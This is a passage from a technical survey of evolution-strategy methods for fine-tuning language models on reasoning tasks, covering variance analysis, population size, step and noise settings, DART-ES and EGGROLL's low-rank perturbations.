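Hyper-ES depends on the directions it takes from GRPO. When Gu and colleagues replaced them with random ones, average accuracy on four arithmetic benchmarks fell from 57.1% to 47.6%. Hyper-ES therefore still needs backpropagation, and its peak memory is about that of GRPO with LoRA. The evolutionary search adds only a modest gain. A grid search over one shared drop rate and scale reached 60.2% on the validation problems and 50.7% on the GSM8K test set. CMA-ES raised the validation score by 3.7 points but the test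 score by only 0.5, so most of its gain was probably overfitting to the 600 problems it used for ranking.

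## Learning from one score per answer

Policy gradients and ES can both learn from a single score for a whole answer. A policy gradient uses the score to raise or lower the probability of each token the model wrote, so its updates get noisier as answers get longer. ES instead uses the score to move the weights toward or away from a whole perturbation, which makes its updates noisier as models get larger.

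### Which tokens earned the score

Suppose a question asks how many pens are left from 3 boxes of 12 after someone gives away 10. Four sampled answers all begin "3 × 12 =". One continues with 36 and reaches the correct answer, 26. The other three continue with 32 and reach 22. The outcome rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, but they don't show that the single token "32" caused all three failures. Working out which tokens made an answer right or wrong is called credit assignment.

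GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is 1.73 for the right answer here and −0.58 for each wrong one. If the answers are equally long, the shared opening gets 1.73 once and −0.58 three times, so its updates cancel. Where the answers diverge, GRPO makes 36 more likely and 32 less likely, as it should. But it also makes everything after the 36 more likely, including phrasing that had nothing to do with the result. Those accidental rewards cancel only over many more samples. PPO trains a value model to assign credit more precisely, though Qiu and colleagues argue that credit for individual tokens is hard to assign correctly in language models and may not help.

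ES doesn't require working out which tokens earned the score. If one perturbed model correctly answers 36 and the others answer 32, its entire perturbation gets the credit. But that perturbation changed billions of weights, and most of those changes probably didn't contribute to the correct answer, so ES has a credit assignment problem over weights instead of tokens.

### Noise from tokens and noise from weights

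Salimans and colleagues compare the variance of the two gradient estimates. For an answer with tokens a₁ to a_T and reward R, the variances are approximately

$$\text{policy gradient: }\;\mathrm{Var}[R]\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Var}[\nabla\log p(a_t)]\qquad\qquad \text{ES: }\;\mathrm{Var}[R]\,\mathrm{Var}[z/\sigma]$$

Here ∇log p(a_t) is the change in the weights that makes token a_t more likely. The policy gradient sums T such terms, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. Reaching the same precision with 10,000-token answers would take about 100 times as many answers as with 100-token ones. The ES expression doesn't contain T.

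Summed over all the weights, the variance of z/σ is d/σ², where d is the number of weights, because z has one random entry per weight. Policy gradients avoid most of this noise because backpropagation identifies which weights affected the sampled tokens. How ES compares with policy gradients depends on the effective dimension of the task. If only a small number of directions affect the reward, comparing the number of weights with the number of tokens, such as 7 billion weights with 3,000 tokens per answer, makes ES look much worse than it is.

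The argument also assumes that no single action has much influence on the reward, that both methods explore to a similar extent, and that the policy gradient is the simplest kind, with a good baseline. Practical methods often reduce the effective T by discounting later rewards or training a value model, which can bias the gradient. Salimans and colleagues therefore recommend ES when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value estimates are available. Lower variance over long episodes did not make ES more data-efficient in their experiments, where it needed 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C, a policy-gradient method, to reach the same final performance on most Atari games.

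In *Exploration in Action Space*, Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2018) propose that exploring through actions is better than exploring through parameters when the number of parameters needed to solve the task exceeds the dimension of each action times the number of actions in sequence. Their follow-up, *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (2019), gives bounds on the number of samples that grow with d² for exploration through parameters and with p²H⁴ for exploration through actions, where d is the number of parameters, p the dimension of an action and H the number of steps. All else being equal, the two bounds are the same when d = pH².

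Neither rule gives a clear answer for language models, because it is unclear what p should be. With 3,000-token answers and p = 1, pH² is 9 million, far below 7 billion weights, which favors policy gradients. If each of about 150,000 possible tokens counts as a dimension, pH² is over a trillion, which favors ES. The 2018 rule favors policy gradients in both cases, unless the task needs far fewer parameters than the model has.

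### What long reasoning answers change

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens on school mathematics and 8,192 on harder problems. By the formula above, an answer four times as long has four times the policy-gradient variance if every token contributes equally. Tokens contribute more when the model is uncertain, and the variance of the gradient with respect to its output scores is about 25 times as large when it is choosing between two equally likely tokens as when one token has a probability of 99%. Much of a written solution is predictable, so the effective T is probably closer to the number of real choices than to the number of tokens.

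Learning is also harder when the model is predictable. If it picks one token 99% of the time, it rarely samples the alternative, so training rarely shows whether the alternative was better. Qiu and colleagues argue that a policy gradient's signal-to-noise ratio therefore gets worse as answers get longer and the model's output becomes more predictable.

Answer length can also affect ES, even though the ES formula doesn't include T. A small change to the weights can alter one early token and, with it, the rest of the solution, and this has more chances to happen in a long answer. The reward then changes abruptly as the weights change. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES works better with such a reward because it averages over nearby weights, while averaging over sampled tokens need not smooth the reward as a function of the weights. They acknowledge that there is still no direct evidence for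 this explanation.

The variance formulas also compare the methods one score at a time, but the methods turn answers into scores differently. In Ba and colleagues' runs, a GRPO update used 8 answers to each of 64 questions, giving 512 advantages, each applied to the tokens of its own answer. An ES update ran 32 perturbed models on 64 questions and averaged the results of those 2,048 answers into 32 scores, one per model. Each average is less noisy than a single right-or-wrong result, but it doesn't show which questions a perturbation helped with.

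### When scores tie

A right-or-wrong reward can also fail to distinguish perturbations at all. Suppose two members of the population answer one question, each with probability p of being right, independently of the other. They tie if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

The probability of a tie is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.82 at p = 0.1. A tie gives no information about which perturbation was better.

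More questions make ties rarer, but perturbed copies of one model tend to get the same questions right, which makes ties more common. If r is the correlation between two copies' results, the probability of a tie on one question becomes 1 − 2p(1−p)(1−r), which is 0.96 at p = 0.1 and r = 0.8. On 64 questions of equal difficulty, two copies get the same total about 12% of the time if their results are independent and 28% if r = 0.8.

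Cho and Han (*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*) use this kind of calculation to explain why recommended population sizes differ so much. Training on cross-entropy works with N = 1, which presumably means one antithetic pair, while training on right-or-wrong rewards often seems to need about 30. They derive a formula for the probability that a pair ties from the model's initial accuracy, the batch size and the correlation within the pair. They tested it on Qwen2.5 models and GSM8K questions without any training, and its average error over 12 configurations was 0.020. For models that could already solve a fair share of the questions, a small population was enough to produce differences in score.

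Cho and Han conclude that very small populations can fail because of z-scoring rather than a shortage of perturbations. Z-scoring two different numbers always turns them into +1 and −1, so getting one more question right causes as large an update as getting thirty more right. In their experiments, training with N = 2 collapsed or made the model worse with z-scoring, but improved accuracy on both GSM8K and TREC without it. They don't claim that N = 2 is always enough, and a weaker model would produce more ties.

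Ba and colleagues found the opposite, that z-scoring gave higher training rewards than no normalization. The two results are compatible. In a larger population, z-scores preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between members. Ba and colleagues' unnormalized formula also multiplies each perturbation by its raw score, so their comparison may mostly show the value of subtracting the mean.

### Why antithetic pairs stop helping

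On a supervised task, the two losses that MeZO compares both depend mostly on how hard the text is, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared part. Ba and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with reasoning rewards. The variance of a difference between two scores X₊ and X₋ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_+-X_-)=\mathrm{Var}(X_+)+\mathrm{Var}(X_-)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_+,X_-)$$

so subtraction removes much of the noise only if the scores rise and fall together. They measured this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with σ = 0.001:

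| What the two perturbed models are scored on | Correlation | Variance of the difference, relative to one score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on fixed SST-2 texts | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Log-probability of fixed GSM8K answers | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Correctness of new GSM8K answers, same sampling seed | 0.13 | 1.99 |
| Correctness of new GSM8K answers, different sampling seeds | 0.02 | 2.78 |

When each model writes its own solution, an early difference in wording can lead to a different result, so the scores share little variation that could cancel. With the same sampling seed, reducing σ to 0.0001 raised the correlation to 0.55 and lowered the relative variance to 0.82. But models that behave this similarly will probably also get tied scores more often.

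Ba and colleagues count subtraction as helpful only if the difference between two scores varies less than a single score, which requires a correlation above about 0.5. This standard is too strict because the two-point formula halves the difference. If the scores have variance v and correlation r, the halved difference has variance v(1−r)/2. Averaging two unpaired members, after subtracting a well-estimated mean, gives v/2. For the same number of evaluations, pairing scores with almost no correlation therefore leaves the noise about the same, rather than doubling it as the table might suggest.

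Their training experiment fits this calculation. Over three epochs on GSM8K, with equal numbers of evaluations, two-point ES did no better than one-point ES on training reward or held-out questions. MeZO needs the second point because it usually tries only one direction per step. ES can instead subtract the population's mean score from each member's score, which removes most of what the scores have in common.

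The cause is less certain than the result. Ba and colleagues attribute it to discrete rewards in their introduction, but in their appendix they attribute it to the combination of newly generated answers and a reward given only at the end. Their measurements can't separate these explanations, because every test with fixed text used a continuous score and every test with new answers used a right-or-wrong reward. Scoring one-word classifications by accuracy would help separate them, since the reward would be discrete but the model wouldn't generate a long solution that could diverge.

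### DART-ES: weighting and repeating questions

Averaging over a batch treats every question alike. DART-ES, by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ES*, keeps a record of which members solved which questions. For each question it computes the pass rate, the share of perturbed models that answered correctly, and maintains a running average p̄ over successive visits. The question's weight is then

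$$w=c+e^{-\kappa\bar p}$$

where c and κ are positive constants. A member's score is the average of the weights of the questions it solved, with zero for those it missed. The program then z-scores these totals and updates the model as ordinary ES does.

With c = 0.5 and κ = 2, for example, a question with an average pass rate of 5% has a weight of 1.40, and one with 90% has a weight of 0.67. If one member solves only the harder question and another solves only the easier one, they tie under ordinary ES, but the first scores higher under DART-ES. The weighting can't help with questions that no member solves, because they add zero to every score. A rare success may also be luck, in which case the larger weight amplifies noise.

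DART-ES also replays questions that the model has not yet mastered but that at least one perturbed model has solved. It keeps these in a buffer and samples the harder ones more often. A question leaves the buffer when its average pass rate reaches a mastery threshold, or when no perturbed model has solved it in a set number of consecutive visits. DART-ES also limits how often a question can return, so that a few hard ones don't dominate training.

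| Test | Ordinary ES | DART-ES |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, average of five models | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| Five harder mathematics benchmarks, 7B model | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| Three benchmarks after instruction tuning | 36.1 | 37.1 |
| Countdown, 14B model | 63.6 | 67.9 |

On GSM8K, DART-ES beat ordinary ES on all five models, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and its average was close to GRPO's. On the harder benchmarks, it gained on three and lost slightly on two. Sun and colleagues don't report how much these results vary between seeds, so gains of about a point are weak evidence, though the consistent direction on GSM8K makes chance a less likely explanation. Replay also takes up places in each batch, so one pass through the training set needs more updates. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of generated answers would show how much of the gain comes from choosing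 questions well.

All these tasks require a single response to a prompt. Credit assignment would be harder for an agent that calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, because one final score may depend on thousands of tokens spread over many decisions. Salimans and colleagues' argument implies that ES should help most there. But unpredictable tool results would add noise to the score for both methods, and greedy decoding would not remove it.

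## Setting the number and size of perturbations

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models with billions of weights using only 30 perturbed models per step, far fewer than classical theory and earlier practice suggested were necessary. In the classical analysis that Malladi and colleagues start from, averaging n random directions permits a step only n/(d+n−1) times as large as gradient descent permits, where d is the number of weights. With 30 directions and 7 billion weights, training would take about 230 million times as many steps as gradient descent. According to Sarkar and colleagues, Salimans and colleagues used up to 1,440 perturbed models on far smaller networks.

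Most explanations replace d with a measure of the curvature of the loss or reward. Qiu co-wrote two of the papers discussed below, so their evidence is not fully independent.

### Counting curvature instead of weights

A noisy step moves the weights in every direction and raises the loss in those where it curves upward. The classical bound assumes that all d directions curve as strongly as the most sharply curved one. Malladi and colleagues' theorem replaces d with the effective rank r, the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest, so the slowdown grows with r/n instead of d/n.

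Suppose 100 directions in a model with 7 billion weights have a curvature of 1 and all the others have a curvature of 0.00000001. The curvatures add up to 100 + 70, so r is 170. If the others have a curvature of 0.000001 instead, r is 7,100. Malladi and colleagues treat the number of large curvatures as an upper limit on r, which is true only if the billions of small curvatures add up to almost nothing.

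The theorem also needs the curvature bound to hold throughout a region around the current weights, large enough to contain the longest step the method could take. Malladi and colleagues justify this by assuming that the model has, in effect, already trained for many steps on the fine-tuning task, which pretraining and a good prompt are meant to approximate. These assumptions guarantee progress only on a single step. To show that training reaches the lowest possible loss L*, they add two more. The first is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality,

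$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,(L-L^*)$$

for some positive constant μ, which rules out flat regions where the loss is still high. The second is that the noise from small batches shrinks at least in proportion to the remaining loss.

Malladi and colleagues cite earlier research rather than measuring r. Some of it studied other neural networks and found that a few curvatures are large and most are close to zero. The rest concerns intrinsic dimension. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of values could fine-tune a pretrained model as effectively as adjusting all its weights. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to 13 parameters. A low intrinsic dimension means that a good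 solution exists in a small subspace, but it doesn't establish that the curvatures around the current weights have a small sum.

Better evidence is that MeZO trained LoRA adapters and prefixes no faster than the full weights. If the number of weights determined the speed, LoRA on OPT-13B should have needed about 2,000 times fewer steps. Still, the theorem covers only smooth losses. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful curvature, so when ES optimizes accuracy, the argument can apply only to the smoothed reward.

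### Why the reward can peak and then fall

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, extend the idea to ES. They propose that most of the improvement comes from a small set of sharply curved directions, and that this set does not grow in proportion to model size. If so, many different perturbations can help because they share components along those directions.

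They also use this account to explain why the reward rose, peaked and then fell under both ES and GRPO when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems with fixed settings. They measured the reward on the training problems, so overfitting can't explain the fall. With ES, the time of the peak and the depth of the decline varied with the population size.

Their model treats the reward near its maximum as a quadratic. If x is the distance from the maximum along a direction with curvature λ, each update changes it to

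$$x\leftarrow(1-\alpha\lambda)\,x+\alpha\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is a fresh Gaussian number. The first term pulls x toward the maximum, quickly if λ is large, and the second adds noise. In their simulation, 16 directions have a curvature of 1 and 112 have a curvature of 0.05. The reward climbs early as the 16 sharp directions settle, then falls as noise builds up in the other 112. A larger population reduces the noise and the decline.

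The equation also shows that the "blessing" is limited. For small steps, the noise in each direction eventually lowers the reward by about ασ²/(4N), whatever that direction's curvature. Flatter directions take longer to reach that loss. In the simulation, the flatter directions account for seven eighths of the final loss of reward, and a language model might have billions of them. Low-dimensional curvature can therefore explain fast early progress with a small population, but the outcome of a long run also depends on how much noise builds up in the nearly flat directions.

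Liang and colleagues looked for the effects of the curvatures but did not measure the curvatures themselves. They report that small populations still contained improving perturbations in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on GSM8K and two multiple-choice benchmarks. A peak followed by a decline fits their account, but it doesn't show how many directions curve. Cognizant, whose laboratory works on these methods, published a summary titled *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026). The summary presents a lower effective curvature dimension in larger models as a finding, which is a stronger claim than the paper's hypothesis.

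### Better models from worse perturbations

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that ES can keep improving a model even when almost no member of the population beats the current model, which the ES literature calls the parent. This suggests that ES does not work by finding improved models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown and 4×4 Sudoku for 500 iterations, with Qiu and colleagues' settings and all 800 training problems in every batch. At first, a substantial share of members beat the parent. Partway through, that share fell to about zero, while the parent kept improving. The same happened with OLMo 2 7B and with a 60,000-weight image classifier trained from scratch.

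A model with one weight x and a reward of −x² shows how this can happen. The parent is at x = 1 and scores −1. With σ = 3, two members at x = 4 and x = −2 score −16 and −4, both worse than the parent. The second member scores higher than the first, so its z-score is +1 and the first's is −1. With α = 0.5, the update moves x from 1 to 0.5 and raises the reward to −0.25. The perturbations were too large for either member to score well, but comparing the two scores still gave the right direction, and the update was much smaller than the perturbations.

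In a large model, the perturbations are also nearly equal in length, typically differing by less than one part in 100,000 with 7 billion weights. Curvature therefore lowers all the members' scores by similar amounts, and subtracting the mean removes most of that shared loss. Dailey and colleagues checked that the remaining differences are informative by scoring the same 300 directions at several noise scales. Directions that did relatively well at a large scale also tended to do well at a small one, even when every large perturbation scored worse than the parent.

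They then modeled the reward as a slope with downward curvature and some noise in the scores. Rewritten in terms of the members' scores, their main result for the expected change in the parent's reward is approximately

$$\Delta R\ \approx\ \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\,\rho^2 S\;-\;\frac{\alpha^2}{N\sigma^2}\,G$$

Here S is the standard deviation of the members' scores, G is how far their mean lies below the parent's score, and ρ² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the gradient. The step size α includes the factor 1/σ, as in Qiu and colleagues' version. The first term is the gain from moving uphill, and the second is the damage from the random part of the update.

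With the published settings, α/σ is 0.5 and the factor before G is 1/120. Suppose the members score 12 points below the parent on average (G = 12), S is 2 points, and a quarter of the variance comes from the gradient. The gain is 0.5 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 points and the damage is 12/120 = 0.1 points, so the parent improves by about 0.15 points. With 8 members instead of 30, the damage rises to 0.375 points and the update makes the parent worse on average. The number of weights isn't in the formula, but it can change G.

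### Gradient estimation or selection

Dailey and colleagues reject the usual descriptions of ES as gradient estimation or selection. They consider an accurate gradient estimate infeasible with 30 members, since by their calculation the random part of an update to 7 billion weights is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. They reject selection because the parent improves even when no member is better than it. When they replaced the weighted sum with the best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to the length of an ordinary update, training still made progress, but less than with the full sum.

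They call the result a "paradigm shift", which is too strong. In their own model, the update points along the gradient on average, so ES still estimates the gradient, though very inaccurately. SPSA also relies only on the difference between two scores, and both of its perturbed models can be worse than the original. The new finding is that the random part of the update does so little damage in a large language model.

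Selection may help more at the start of training, when better members are common. This fits Gan and Isola's claim that models specialized for different tasks are dense around pretrained weights.

The paradox also gives a rough lower limit on the number of curved directions. The best of 30 normally distributed scores is usually about two standard deviations above the mean, so for all 30 to fall below the parent, G must be at least roughly 2S. In the quadratic model, this requires curvature spread over the equivalent of at least eight equally curved directions. By the end of the Sudoku run, the gap was several standard deviations, which implies more directions. Tens or hundreds would still be very few among billions, so this is compatible with Liang and colleagues' hypothesis.

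### How large a perturbation should be

Small perturbations produce better members but worse training. On Sudoku, Dailey and colleagues found much slower progress with σ at 0.0001 or 0.00025 than at 0.001, although more of the members beat the parent. They attribute this to a jagged reward. Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, but accuracy still fluctuates over changes in the weights much smaller than σ. With a small σ, these fluctuations hide the slope. With a large one, curvature hides it instead. In their model,

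$$\rho^2=\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\lambda_i^2+\dfrac{\nu^2}{\sigma^2}},\qquad \sigma_{\text{best}}=\left(\frac{2\nu^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\right)^{1/4}$$

where g is the gradient, λᵢ are the curvatures, and ν is the standard deviation of the fluctuations. The best σ changes slowly, since a fourfold cut in ν only halves it. Averaging over more questions reduces ν, and the measured reward was smoother on 800 problems than on 50. A sweep of σ on Sudoku gave the expected shape, with worse results at both ends.

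Rounding may also have made the smallest setting look worse, if the weights were in bf16.

Sarkar and colleagues analyze how σ should change as models grow. A perturbation's length is about σ√d, so it goes to zero if σ shrinks faster than d^(−1/2). They prove that in this case, which they call the linearization regime, the ES update becomes linear and converges to the gradient, even for many objectives with jumps. Larger noise leads to the critical regime and then to divergence.

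This result applies as d grows without limit, so it doesn't determine which σ suits a particular model. With σ fixed at 0.001, the perturbation length is 22 for a model with 0.5 billion weights and 84 for one with 7 billion. Scaling σ with d^(−1/2) to keep the length at 22 would require a σ of 0.00027 for the larger model, close to the 0.00025 that did poorly on Sudoku. A right-or-wrong reward also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an update that converged to its exact gradient would leave the model unchanged, and in practice σ has to be large enough to change some answers.

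### The argument that direct ES cannot work at this scale

Gu and colleagues argue from two lemmas that direct ES is ineffective and unstable in billion-weight models. The first lemma is that perturbations are nearly orthogonal to the gradient, and that this holds even for the best-aligned member unless the population grows exponentially with the number of weights, d. Dailey and colleagues' model is consistent with this. With 30 members and 7 billion weights, the expected cosine between the update and the gradient is at most about 0.00007.

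The disagreement comes from the second lemma, in which the sideways parts of the updates accumulate into a random walk. The lemma assumes the useful part is negligible, so it can't show that ES makes no progress. Dailey and colleagues keep the useful part. If the gradient's direction stays roughly constant, that part grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the random walk grows only with the square root of that number. After 500 updates the random part would still be about 700 times as long as the useful part, so Gu and colleagues are right about the geometry. But they judge the update by its angle and length, while Dailey and colleagues judge it by reward, which movement in flat directions barely reduces.

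Gu and colleagues' own baseline, CMA-ES on LoRA adapters, gave mixed results. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, its weight change was about 280 times as long as GRPO's and had a cosine of 0.00009 with it, and accuracy on the GSM8K test set fell by a percentage point. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the same method raised average accuracy on four arithmetic benchmarks from 70.7% to 72.0%, nearly half of GRPO's gain, so a search that moves mostly sideways can still improve a model.

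### Choosing σ, α and N

For full-weight fine-tuning, the published settings of N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 are a reasonable start. Scoring the parent at every iteration adds only one evaluation to the 30 and is worth doing. The members' average score is a poor substitute because it can fall while the parent improves.

σ is the first setting to check. One test is to score the same 30 directions at σ = 0.0005 and σ = 0.001 on the same questions. If the directions rank similarly at both scales, the scores contain usable information about direction. If the rankings look unrelated and the scores barely differ, σ is probably too small or there are too few questions. If most of the perturbed models write nonsense, σ is too large.

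The next step is to balance α against N. Halving α halves the gain per update and cuts the damage to a quarter, while doubling N halves the damage without changing the gain. You can read S and G directly from the log and roughly estimate ρ² from the parent's actual progress. The gain shrinks with the gradient late in training, so a step size that worked early may become too large.

Dailey and colleagues tested population size at checkpoints from the Sudoku run, drawing 30 independent updates for each value of N. The average improvement rose with N and leveled off at around N = 30. They kept α fixed, however, so the result doesn't show that 30 is the best population size in general. In their model, a larger population permits a larger step, and with the best α for each N, the gain per update grows in proportion to N until the steps start to overshoot. Over that range, the gain per evaluation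 stays about the same, so a large population is useful mainly for running many GPUs at once.

Training is less reliable with smaller populations. On GSM8K, runs with N = 8 and N = 16 declined late in training for a model with 0.5 billion weights, while larger models tolerated N = 16. This is the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty grew in proportion to the number of weights. Very small populations also produce more ties when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining, unlike fine-tuning, needed large populations, and they tested up to 1,048,576 members.

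With a fixed number of answers per update, using more members means using fewer questions. If noise in the scores dominates and averages out across questions, the model gives about the same gain either way, provided α is adjusted. Once the scores are reliable, extra questions help less, and extra members are a better use of compute. The questions still have to be varied enough to represent the task.

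| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Every member is worse, but the parent improves | normal later in training | no change |
| Members' scores barely differ and the parent stalls | σ too small, or too few questions | raise σ or add questions |
| Most members score near zero | σ too large | lower σ, and α with it |
| The parent gets worse from the start | α too large for N | lower α or raise N |
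| The parent peaks and then declines | noise building up as the gradient shrinks | return to the best checkpoint, then lower α or raise N |

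## Using low-rank and subspace perturbations

Large populations permit larger steps and can keep many GPUs busy, but evaluating them takes a lot of compute if every member has a dense perturbation, with an independent random number for each weight. EGGROLL, developed by Sarkar and colleagues, builds each perturbation from two thin matrices, so thousands of members can share most of their arithmetic. Other methods search only a small part of the weight space. Low-rank noise reduces accuracy surprisingly little in wide matrices, but restricting the search to a fixed subspace can exclude good solutions.

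### Why dense noise leaves a GPU idle

A GPU multiplies numbers much faster than it reads them from memory. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but reads only 3.35 trillion bytes per second. If it performs fewer than about 300 operations per byte, it spends part of its time waiting for data. Ordinary inference reaches this ratio by reading each weight matrix once and using it for hundreds of inputs.

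Dense perturbations prevent that reuse. Suppose 1,000 members each pass one input through a 4096×4096 matrix. The multiplications take about 0.03 milliseconds. But each member has its own 16.8 million random numbers, which take up 34 MB, and reading 34 GB for the whole population takes about 10 milliseconds, roughly 300 times as long. Adding members increases memory traffic in proportion to computation. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that the GPU performs less than one operation per byte at any population size.

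One remedy is to use each perturbation on many inputs. Keeping an H100 fully busy with a matrix 8,192 wide requires applying each perturbation to at least 324 inputs at once. Qiu and colleagues' Countdown runs, which used a population of 30, already reach more than half that number with 200 questions per member. EGGROLL is most useful for populations of hundreds or thousands, where each member answers only a few questions.

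### One shared multiplication

For an m×n weight matrix W, EGGROLL draws an m×r matrix A and an n×r matrix B of Gaussian numbers. The rank r is small, often 1. The perturbation is

$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}AB^\top$$

Each entry of ABᵀ is a sum of r products with variance 1, and dividing by √r brings the variance of the sum back to 1, as in dense noise. When an input x reaches the layer, the perturbed output is

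$$(W+\sigma E)x=Wx+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}A(B^\top x)$$

The program computes Bᵀx, which is only r numbers, and multiplies A by the result, so it never has to build E. For example, if the rank is one and A = (1, −2), B = (0.5, 1) and x = (2, 3), then Bᵀx is 4, and the correction before multiplying by σ is 4 × (1, −2) = (4, −8). Building ABᵀ, whose rows are (0.5, 1) and (−1, −2), and multiplying it by x gives the same answer with more work.

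All members use the same W, so the GPU can compute Wx for the whole population in one large multiplication. For a 4096×4096 matrix, a rank-one perturbation needs 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, which reduces the noise for 1,000 members from 34 GB to 16 MB. For a matrix 8,192 wide, the rank-one correction adds about 0.03% to the arithmetic, and the batch needed to keep an H100 busy grows only from 324 inputs to 352.

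Software that serves many LoRA adapters on one base model performs the same calculation. Sarkar and colleagues could therefore run EGGROLL on transformers through vLLM by treating each member as a rank-one adapter.

To compute a rank-one update, the program stacks the members' A vectors in one matrix and their B vectors in another, multiplies each row of the first by that member's score, and gets the weighted sum from a single matrix multiplication. For reasoning tasks, EGGROLL subtracts each question's mean score, as GRPO does, but divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch. This avoids the extra weight GRPO gives to very easy and very hard questions.

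### Many rank-one changes can add up to a full-rank one

In a rank-one perturbation, every row is a multiple of the same row, Bᵀ. A sum of several such perturbations can have a higher rank. For example, the column (1, 0) times the row (1, 0) is a 2×2 matrix with a 1 in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere. The column (0, 1) times the row (0, 1) has its 1 in the lower right corner instead. The sum of these two matrices is the identity matrix, which has rank 2.

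In general, N members with rank-r perturbations produce an update of rank min(Nr, m, n) to an m × n matrix. A LoRA adapter, by contrast, limits the total change over a run to rank r. Sarkar and colleagues state that the updates in their main experiments all had full rank. Their listed Countdown settings don't fit this, because 256 members with rank-one perturbations produce an update of rank at most 256, which is less than full rank for larger matrices. The discrepancy probably matters little, because each update uses new noise and ten updates can together reach rank 2,560.

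### What the 91% figure measures

EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the throughput of pure batch inference and was more than 100 times faster than dense ES. Sarkar and colleagues measured these speeds on a single GPU with a linear model 8,192 wide, not a language model, and generated the noise before the timing began. Low-rank noise takes so little memory that generating it in advance is practical. The test consists almost entirely of the operation that EGGROLL speeds up, so a complete training run should gain less. On three small multi-agent games, with networks 64 units wide, EGGROLL trained up to 2.4 times as fast as dense ES.

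Low-rank noise doesn't reduce the memory a transformer needs for the tokens it has already generated, so Sarkar and colleagues ran most of their language-model experiments on RWKV-7, a recurrent model whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. The version with 7 billion weights could generate 8,192 answers in parallel on eight GPUs.

EGGROLL's rank-one noise makes it faster than dense ES, and in tests with small networks it usually performed at least as well. Across 16 control and game tasks, it did about as well on seven, better on seven and worse on two.

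### The average update is a filtered gradient

With dense Gaussian noise, averaging the perturbations, weighted by their scores, gives the gradient of the smoothed reward up to a constant factor. This result depends on the noise being Gaussian. At low rank, each entry of E is a product of Gaussian numbers or a sum of a few such products, so EGGROLL's use of the Gaussian formula is an approximation.

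For bounded rewards, Sarkar and colleagues prove that the error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/r as the rank r rises. The error of such approximations usually shrinks only in proportion to 1/√r, but here the symmetry of the noise removes the slower term. The theorem does not give the size of the error at rank one. Another of their theorems covers rank one, but only in the limit of very many weights and with σ shrinking fast enough.

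A preprint from September 2026, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* by Kaya and Hashemi, works out the average update at any fixed rank and σ. The analysis breaks the reward into waves, cosines that rise and fall as the weights change. Each wave has a matrix T, and T's singular values s₁, s₂ and so on measure how fast the wave oscillates along T's independent directions. EGGROLL's average update is the gradient of the reward smoothed by the low-rank noise, except that the part along direction j shrinks by the factor

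$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2 s_j^2/r}$$

This filter damps fast oscillations more than slow ones, so it can also change the gradient's direction. For a wave with singular values 1 and 2, the gradient is twice as large along the second direction as along the first. With σ = r = 1, the filter changes the two parts from 1 and 2 to 0.5 and 0.4, so the update favors the first direction. If σ is reduced to 0.001, the filter multiplies the two parts by 0.999999 and 0.999996, which leaves the wave almost unchanged. The filter matters only where the reward varies over distances comparable to σ.

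When the reward is quadratic, the average update equals the gradient at every rank r and every σ. The scores of an antithetic pair give the exact slope along E, which is the dot product of E with the gradient G. The average of that slope times E is G whenever the entries of E are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Rank-one noise meets both conditions. For other rewards, the leading error specific to low rank depends on the reward's third derivatives and is proportional to σ²/r.

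With a large σ, the filter can even make the updates push weights away from a local maximum. Kaya and Hashemi use a few cosines to construct a reward on 2×2 matrices that has a strict local maximum at the zero matrix, both before and after smoothing. With σ = 1, the average update pushes nearby weights away from this maximum along one direction if the perturbations have rank one, but pulls them back if the perturbations have rank two.

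Following the filtered gradient can have this effect, although following the gradient of the smoothed reward could not. The filtered gradient need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no single quantity that the updates climb. Kaya and Hashemi prove that it fails to be a gradient for some reward unless the noise is equally likely to point in every direction, as dense Gaussian noise is.

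The construction shows that the problem can occur when σ is chosen to cause it. Kaya and Hashemi found no sign of the problem in two small blocks of weights in Qwen3-0.6B. When they averaged the updates from 8,192 antithetic pairs, the cosine with the backpropagation gradient was between 0.980 and 0.984 at every rank from 1 to 8. However, they measured next-token loss, which is smoother than a right-or-wrong reward.

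### How much noise rank one adds

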